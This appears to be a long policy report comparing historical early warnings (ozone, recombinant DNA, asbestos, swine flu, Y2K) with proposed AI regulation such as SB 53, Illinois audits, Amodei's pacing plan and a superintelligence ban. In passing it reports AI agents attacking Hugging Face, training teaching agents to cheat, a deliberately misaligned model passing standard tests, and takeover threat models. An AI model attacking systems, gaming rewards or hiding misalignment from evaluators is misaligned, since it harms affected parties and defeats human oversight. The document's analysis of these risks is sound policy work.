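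The AI Futures Project compares the dismissal of speculative risks with the early days of Covid-19. In March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The first group was right. One example proves little, and the project partly concedes this by mentioning the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, when the feared disaster never came. Its members ask only that people make the best judgement they can and not treat great uncertainty as proof of safety.

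Resilience is weakest against the danger the warnings describe. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest investing in defensive uses of AI, but if nobody knows how to align advanced AI, the defenders' systems could be misaligned too. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading powerful AI widely would make it easier for governments to respond in an emergency. It points out that a government can tighten sanctions more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a few large banks can also fail together.

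Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project both want transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as perhaps 75% allies. They disagree about measures that would restrict development before a catastrophe looks likely to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject most of these because they expect there to be time to adapt, while the AI Futures Project would consider them now because it expects governments to have only a short time in which they can still act.

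## How did early warnings about other technologies turn out?

Governments have also had to decide how to respond to warnings about other technologies before the evidence was settled, and in several cases it is now clear who was right. These cases show which kinds of evidence held up, how long governments took to act, and what happened when they acted on a mistaken belief. They can't be used to estimate how likely loss of control is, because people remember the most dramatic successes and failures and forget the rest.

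### Ozone: rules before proof

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and non-toxic, in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. They could explain how the loss would happen but had no observations of it. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) points out that scientists did not expect noticeable losses until the middle of the 21st century.

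Molina and Rowland asked governments to ban CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Consumers boycotted the sprays, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries soon phased them out. These sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and manufacturers had other ways to make them. But other uses of CFCs kept growing and offset the reduction.

A global treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed only in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalls that computer models often gave contradictory predictions as scientists refined them. When governments signed the treaty, measurements had shown neither the predicted ozone loss over the middle latitudes nor any of the predicted harm. Six months later, in March 1988, scientists proved that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

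The treaty is therefore an example of action before full proof, but governments weren't acting on theory alone. British scientists had reported the ozone hole in May 1985. Nobody had predicted it or proved its cause, but it was a large, measured change in the ozone layer. The aerosol bans of the 1970s are a better example of action before anyone had observed damage, and they were fairly cheap.

Negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol so that governments could change it as the science improved. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90, and their production has fallen by almost 99%. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would prevent about 1.6 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States.

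Waiting still did harm, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. Willi and colleagues calculate that if the world had used existing technology to start replacing CFCs in 1975, the ozone hole would have been smaller and the ozone layer would recover sooner. They don't call the delay unreasonable, since the science was disputed at the time.

### Recombinant DNA: scientists who stopped themselves

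In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to work with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a colleague warned him that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed part of the work. In July 1974 he and ten others asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, including any that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

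About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes a quarrelsome conference. James Watson, who had helped launch the pause, now wanted to end it without the strict categories one panel had proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, held out for tighter limits than his colleagues wanted. In the final vote, only four or five people opposed a statement that let most research resume under safeguards. This near-consensus is less impressive than it sounds because Berg had chosen the participants, and nearly all of them were scientists with an interest in resuming work.

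The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Enforceable rules followed the public warning by only seven months because the NIH could already withhold money from laboratories that disobeyed. The full guidelines of 1976 matched the precautions to the danger. The safest experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

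The NIH substantially relaxed the rules starting at the end of 1978, as researchers gained experience and the feared hazards failed to appear. The hazards still hadn't appeared when Fredrickson, who had issued the guidelines as NIH director, wrote his history. Since nothing went wrong after the NIH loosened the rules, the rules alone probably hadn't been preventing a disaster. But Berg's group had said only that the experiments might be dangerous, and the pause lasted less than a year.

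Fredrickson also points out that the experiments that looked most dangerous were the ones that could show whether the danger was real. Containment let scientists run those experiments and find out, which a permanent ban would have prevented.

The episode is evidence against Robert Higgs's view that governments rarely give back powers they gain in a crisis, though the NIH committee was still meeting in 1990. The rules were easy to loosen partly because they were agency guidelines with a procedure for amending them. Federal and state legislators proposed stricter controls, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry* (2015) recounts. None of the legislators' bills became law. If they had, loosening the rules might have taken much longer.

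### Asbestos: a century of delay

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when a British factory inspector reported that the dust was injuring workers. Britain required factories to control the dust in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. More than 2,000 people a year in Britain still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, because the disease can take decades to develop.

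The inspector was describing people who were already ill, not predicting harm. The delay shows that even evidence of actual harm may not prompt quick action when an industry depends on a material and its victims die long after exposure. The Agency says such delays are common because the costs of prevention come early and fall on identifiable companies, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to trace.

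### The famines that didn't come

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He had evidence, since population was growing quickly and India had just suffered two severe droughts. Famines killed millions of people during the decade, including in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but nowhere near hundreds of millions.

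Ehrlich underestimated how much farmers and plant breeders could increase food production. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972, largely because of new varieties. His warning didn't prompt India to adopt them, since the country had imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed from Mexico in 1966, two years before his book appeared.

His mistake was to use a real trend to predict a catastrophe with a specific date and death toll. Some of the AI warnings contain the same kind of prediction.

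Fear of overpopulation also encouraged measures that were hard to reverse. In 1976 the Indian government sterilised more than six million men, many under pressure. The campaign had several causes besides Western alarm about population, but it shows that acting on a mistaken warning can do permanent harm.

### Did caution about nuclear power cost lives?

Some critics of precaution think fear of nuclear accidents has caused more deaths than the accidents themselves. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and other fossil fuels. If they are right, each coal plant that a country built instead of a reactor led to more deaths.

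The risk analyst John Graham blames caution after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for a halt in new American reactors. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reply in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) that the industry was already in trouble. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of their 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled another nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

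Their reply weakens Graham's account of the United States, but it doesn't apply to Germany, which closed working reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because Germany burned more coal. The estimate depends on uncertain models of how air pollution affects health, but it is hard to dispute that the closures increased deaths.

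The German deaths illustrate Sunstein's point that people overlook the dangers of precautions. A precaution can also be hard to reverse, since a country that stops building reactors loses the engineers and suppliers who know how to build them.

### How often are alarms false?

Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often governments had regulated a danger that didn't exist. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation or needless scares, and called a case a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't real. Their table of cases gives these totals:

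| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| Nobody regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Avoiding one risk would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them shouldn't stop governments from taking justified precautions.

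Their count is correct, but it can't support such a broad conclusion. If all 32 undecided risks turned out to be harmless, there could be 36 false alarms, or 41% of cases instead of 5%. It is also very hard to prove that a substance is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

The count of false alarms is lower still because it includes only those that led to regulation. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is left out because no government restricted the vaccine. That rule makes sense in a study of regulators, but it makes the count a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong.

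In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that some risks counted as "real" under the criteria in an earlier version of the analysis even though nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance because regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions were treated as facts. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The choice of cases could bias the result in either direction. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation, who had a reason to pick the clearest false alarms. But they also listed acid rain, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, which added real dangers to the total. The missed warnings that Hansen and Tickner compare with their four false alarms were also hand-picked, so comparing the two collections can't establish which mistake is more common.

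### A unanimous mistake

The 1976 swine flu warning is the most instructive of the four false alarms. In January, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. In March, leading experts met President Ford and voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time the government suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

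The decision was more reasonable than it looks now. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the country about $7 billion. Even if vaccination had prevented only half of such a loss, it would have paid for itself at a fairly low probability:

$135 million ÷ (0.5 × $7 billion) ≈ 4%

This leaves out the vaccine's side effects and the lawsuits that followed, which would raise the threshold. A decision can be sensible on the evidence available and still turn out to be unnecessary, so counting false alarms doesn't show how many decisions were bad.

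One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, but they barely discussed the idea. The programme continued despite two studies suggesting that the virus was mild. The experts' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because the meetings had left little room for dissent.

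### When prevention works

In the late 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, a problem known as Y2K. Programmers warned that banks, power grids and other systems might fail at New Year. Governments and companies spent at least $300 billion on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong. Many people decided that Y2K had been a hoax.

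In the prevention paradox, a successful response to a danger makes the warning look like a false alarm. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who coined the term, used it for a different problem. Suppose Farah thinks there is a 50% chance the Y2K bug was dangerous. She expects a quiet New Year with 99% probability if the bug was harmless, and 90% if it was dangerous but programmers had repaired it. By Bayes' rule, a quiet New Year should lower her estimate to about 48%. If nobody had repaired anything, and a dangerous bug would then have left a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, her estimate should fall to about 17%.

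Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States on preparing for the Y2K bug and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But both countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

The ozone treaty has also faded from memory. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* contrasts press reports of impending doom in the 1980s with the near silence after the ban. In this case scientists can check whether the ban worked, and they have measured less chlorine in the stratosphere since it took effect.

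Anyone whose forecast fails can also use the paradox as an excuse, claiming that the warning prevented the harm. That claim needs its own evidence, such as signs that people acted differently because of the warning and that outcomes were worse where they didn't. Ehrlich's forecast fails this test. If AI companies improve their security and no takeover happens, both sides will probably claim to have been right.

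### What carries over to loss of control

| Case | Who warned, on what evidence | Expert opinion | Time until action | Was the measure reversible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | University chemists; a chemical mechanism | Disputed until the late 1980s | About 4 years for US aerosols, 13 for the treaty | Yes | Warning correct |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers in the field; possible accidents | Split over how strict to be | 7 months for interim rules | Yes, relaxed within 4 years | Hazards didn't appear |
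| Asbestos | A factory inspector; sick workers | Slow to agree | 33 years for dust rules, 101 for a full British ban | Yes | Warning correct, many deaths |
| Famine | A biologist; population trends | Divided | Varied by country | Often not, for sterilisation | Forecast wrong |
| Swine flu | Government health experts; 12 sick soldiers | Unanimous at the key meeting | 2 months | Not for people already vaccinated | Epidemic didn't come |
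| Nuclear power | Scientists and the public; possible and actual accidents | Divided over the odds | Varied by country | Difficult once skills are lost | Rare accidents, more coal smoke |

The AI warnings most resemble those about recombinant DNA, because both come from people working in the field. But nearly all the scientists at Asilomar worked at universities or public laboratories, and one agency paid for most of the American research. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so one that pauses alone may lose business to its rivals. Even Berg was sceptical in 2008 that such a conference could happen again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

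Countries agreed to a treaty on CFCs even though the companies that made them had opposed strict controls for years. When the British government stopped funding its ozone researchers in Antarctica in 1985, the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for the work. According to Benedick, the manufacturers wanted the uncertainty settled either way so that they could plan. AI companies that want predictable rules might have a similar reason to pay for independent research.

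The ozone and DNA cases also show that governments can design rules to change with the evidence. The Montreal Protocol became stricter as the case against CFCs grew stronger, while the NIH guidelines became looser as fears faded. Governments could likewise tighten or loosen rules on AI.

The evidence about AI is weaker in one important respect. Molina and Rowland proposed a specific chemical reaction that other chemists could test. AI researchers can show that training sometimes teaches agents to cheat, but they don't agree on how cheating would lead to a lasting takeover. No one has observed harm of the predicted kind from AI, since people contained the agents in every known incident, but no one had observed harm from CFCs in 1974 either. Governments began by regulating spray cans, which were easy to replace. The most capable AI may have no equally easy substitute.

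Biologists could also make their experiments safer by weakening the bacteria. AI developers have no equally reliable method, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The biggest difference may be how quickly the harm arrives. Ozone loss built up over decades, so a treaty that took 13 years could still prevent most of the damage. Christiano fears a takeover within three years, which would leave no time for such a treaty. The NIH acted within months, but only because it already controlled the research funding.

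People who warn about AI could also learn from how campaigners talked about ozone. Benedick thinks the ozone campaigners kept their credibility because they generally avoided sensational claims. He contrasts them with climate activists who spread panic during the hot summer of 1988 and lost the public's attention when the following summers were more normal. Coxon has said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If nothing like that has happened by then, many people will probably stop listening, even though that would be little evidence about the risk in 2035.

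## Which regulatory measures do the warnings support?

Governments can respond to the warnings in four ways, from weakest to strongest: require AI companies to report what they do, require independent audits, give officials the power to delay or block a model, or ban some kinds of AI outright. Only the last two count as substantial regulation in the sense used here, because only they let someone outside the company stop a project.

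Each step makes sense only to someone with certain beliefs about the danger:

| Step | Probability of catastrophe | How near it is | Would a warning come in time? | Cost if the warnings are wrong | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | More than negligible | Any date after the law takes effect | Probably, if companies share what they see | Staff time and some lost secrecy | Easily, by repeal |
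| Independent audits | Low but real | Far enough away for auditors to get ready | Probably, but companies might miss or hide it | Fees, and a burden on any small firms covered | Fairly easily, though auditors may lobby to keep the work |
| Power to delay or block | Moderate | Possibly within a few years | Perhaps, but too late to start writing a law | Benefits arrive later, and officials may abuse the power | A waiting period can expire, but an agency tends to last |
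| Prohibition | High, or lower if the loss would be total | Close, or impossible to date | Probably not before the irreversible step | Large benefits lost for years, and rivals may get ahead | By repeal, but skilled teams may have broken up |

The probabilities in the table are relative because, as the earlier threshold model showed, the chance of disaster needed to justify a measure falls as the possible loss grows. The beliefs about warning signs reverse further down the table, because reporting is most useful if there will be something to report before a disaster, while a ban makes most sense if there won't be.

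### How California came to start with reporting

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them extensively and build in a way to shut them down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. It would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

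Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and thought it required very little. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the deep-learning boom, opposed it. Li feared that developers would stop sharing their models openly if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Fisher Phillips attributes the veto to fears for California's competitiveness, but Newsom also objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their uses were.

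Newsom then turned to a group of experts co-led by Li. Their report emphasised disclosure and gathering evidence over detailed controls. The next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). The split among scientists probably made the veto easier, since eminent scientists would have backed either decision. It also favoured reporting requirements, because people can accept them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

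SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which include loss of control of a model, according to BillTrack50's summary. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

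Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the case that structured reporting builds the evidence for later rules without halting a valuable technology. But California's law, SB 53, depends heavily on companies being honest and alert. A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident, and OpenAI did not notice at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. This isn't necessarily dishonest, but it suggests that a company can satisfy the law without revealing how it really makes decisions.

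### Who should the rules cover?

David Sacks's objection about fixed costs applies to small models as well as small companies. VandeHei and Allen report him as saying that Amodei's rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If every customised model needed its own risk assessment, a firm with 50 of them would need 50.

A law can avoid this by regulating companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend covering only the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Dean Ball later joined the Trump administration's science office. He and Ramakrishnan argue that rules based on a model's technical features soon become outdated, and that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing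 power used to run it. Under their approach, the firm with 50 custom models would have no obligations.

A threshold aimed at the largest developers suits the warnings about loss of control, which mostly concern the few companies at the frontier. It suits other dangers less well. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long pointed out that people can download smaller models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could also fall below SB 53's revenue limit while building a more dangerous system than its larger rivals. A threshold based on research spending would cover it.

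### Audits, from 2028

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first American law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 (Carahsoft, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), although the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws.

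SB 315 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use and report any critical incident within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)). Covering internal use matters because the feared acceleration of AI research would happen inside the companies, possibly with models the public never sees.

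The audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. Amodei's timeline of six to 12 months for a dangerous swarm will have passed by then, and Coxon thinks things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The delay is sensible if the danger is several years away, since auditors have to learn a job that hardly anyone has done. For someone who accepts the shorter timelines, the delay is the law's biggest flaw.

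An audit can also confirm that a company follows its own plan without showing that the plan is any good. Responding to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks take supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties, whereas an evaluator invited in by a company can only report what they see. Mowshowitz adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

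A government test has the same weakness if its result has no consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the federal AI-testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. The test would therefore matter only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. The Institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

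Federal policy so far relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include safety assessments by internal and external auditors and allow for later regulation, but no company has to comply. The accord does little harm compared with a law if the warnings are wrong, but if they are right, its effectiveness depends on every signatory keeping its word when a rival might not.

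### The power to delay or block

The European Union already has the legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In August, Anthropic was on track for $65 billion in yearly revenue; at that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

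However, the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission can keep a dangerous product from European customers, but it would struggle to stop a company in California from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, addresses this gap. His views had changed a good deal during the year. In January he still wanted to start with transparency. By June he wanted mandatory outside tests for several dangers, including loss of control, and an agency that could block or withdraw models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they fly (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). In November he extended this power to training and to models that companies use only internally. Amodei lists five principles for a law:

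- *Risk assessments* whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- *Testing* by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block.
- *Embedded evaluators* with roughly the access employees have.
- *A speed limit* on AI that improves AI.
- *Pacing*, which means blocking models that reach set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

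The speed limit is the most original of these measures. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model significantly more capable than earlier ones before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

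Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, which limits how much the rule would slow research. When models improve gradually, AI that is two or three months old is nearly as good as the newest. But the rule would slow research more as progress sped up. In the central calculation by Chan and colleagues, the doubling time eventually falls to about two weeks. Researchers limited to AI at least 60 days old would then be about four doublings behind, so progress would probably never reach that speed.

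### Is a 90-day wait too weak?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put the proposals into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and estimated how long each would delay two milestones. One is full automation of AI research, and the other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
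|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland calls the 60- to 90-day wait helpful but wants a longer one. He thinks learning to align superintelligence will take many years, not the year or two he believes Amodei's plan assumes. These estimates are very uncertain, and the project's forecasts have moved back and forth within a year. The estimates also assume, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that made 20 small upgrades might argue that none was significant.

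The same figures suggest that the rule would do little harm if the warnings are wrong. People would get most of AI's benefits a few months late. That delay would be a real loss for a patient waiting for a new drug, but a much smaller one than opponents of a long pause have in mind. A critic can't easily claim both that the wait would hardly slow AI and that it would ruin the industry.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model shows how hard it is to judge a delay by its length. Amodei called it substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still have been useful, since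 Amodei said it let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, as The Straits Times reports. Nobody outside the company has said how serious those problems were.

Other critics think the plan would fail even with longer waits. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably tell whether a model will be dangerous. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams).

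Their objection is strong, because standard tests failed to detect a model that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned. It applies mainly to Amodei's fifth principle, which requires an official to decide whether safety has kept up with capability. The waiting period requires less judgement, because an inspector can check when a model was finished and what the company used it for. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would also avoid much of the guesswork. These limits would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, so they would do more harm than the waiting period if the fears proved unfounded.

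### Who checks the officials?

A power to halt research could do harm. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A president could use this power to punish a company that criticised him, or to favour one that donated to his campaign. An agency might also block useful models because officials get more blame for an accident than for a cure that arrives late.

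Amodei doesn't ignore this as completely as Le Pogam suggests. He wants officials to follow a defined administrative process whenever they decide to block a model, so that they can't make arbitrary or secret judgements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned in June against overly broad powers. Lifland doubts that a process can prevent contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

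Neither answer would satisfy someone who distrusts the present administration, but the government already intervenes without a law made for the purpose. In June it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A statute could require officials to publish their reasons for such an order, let a court review it quickly, and make it lapse after a month or two unless they renewed it. Such a statute might restrain the executive as well as the companies.

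The waiting period is also harder to abuse than a general power to block, because it applies automatically to every company. But the agency could abuse its discretion to lengthen the period, so that discretion would need the same safeguards.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo that also calls for limits. They propose that the industry cap how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise the cap as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Altman and Brockman propose the cap because they think that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

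A cap needs something to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next)

If a model improves from giving each correct next word a probability of one in ten to one in five, its perplexity falls from 10 to 5. Perplexity is harder to game than an exam with published questions, and OpenAI has promised to release its own figures over time.

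Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which reports these problems, also notes that the memo doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The memo gives governments no particular role.

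OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) set out a more definite plan than the new memo, with stronger enforcement, though the memo has a better reason for urgency. The 2023 paper suggested an international authority that could inspect and audit the largest projects and restrict how companies used their systems. It also raised the idea of limiting how much the best AI could improve each year. Smaller projects would have been exempt.

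Altman and Brockman make a good argument for common rules, though it perhaps supports a law better than the agreement they propose. They say that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. A law that bound every American laboratory would leave the laboratories' relative positions much the same, and none would fall behind by being the most careful.

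State legislators had already called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. The signatories turned to the companies because AI was moving so quickly, but did not regard this as a replacement for government action.

### A ban on superintelligence

The ban that the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for would end once there was public support and a scientific consensus on safety. It could still last indefinitely, because scientists have argued for a decade about whether the danger exists and may never agree that it has gone.

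On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

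The hardest part of a ban could be defining superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover a system no better than an ordinary professional, and perhaps some models already on sale. Their press release describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), but most of the warnings are about systems far beyond the best humans. A narrower definition would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits, but regulators would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it.

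Someone can support a ban without thinking catastrophe likely, provided that the loss would be total and no weaker measure would work in time. The argument depends mostly on the last condition, because a person who expects clear warnings and an effective power to block has little reason to want a ban as well. Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. His view supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one, since better alignment would remove the reason for the ban.

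If the warnings are wrong, a ban would do by far the most harm of the four steps. Amodei entered the field because he hoped AI would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. Congress could repeal the ban, but that wouldn't help people who had died waiting for those treatments, and researchers might have moved abroad.

Sanders's case for the bill also shows how politicians can overstate scientists' opinions. Announcing it, he said scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat. Surveys don't support so strong a claim, since the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. In December he said, more accurately, that many of the most knowledgeable people believe AI can't be controlled. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. He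 called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). His estimate of the risk is well above the median in any of the surveys of AI researchers.

### What if China doesn't slow down?

The best argument for federal restraint is that an American law can't bind Chinese laboratories. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. If a law delayed American AI by longer than that, Chinese companies would reach the dangerous stage first. The risk of losing control might be no lower, and the United States would have less say over how anyone handled it. In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered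 the Hardest Test*).

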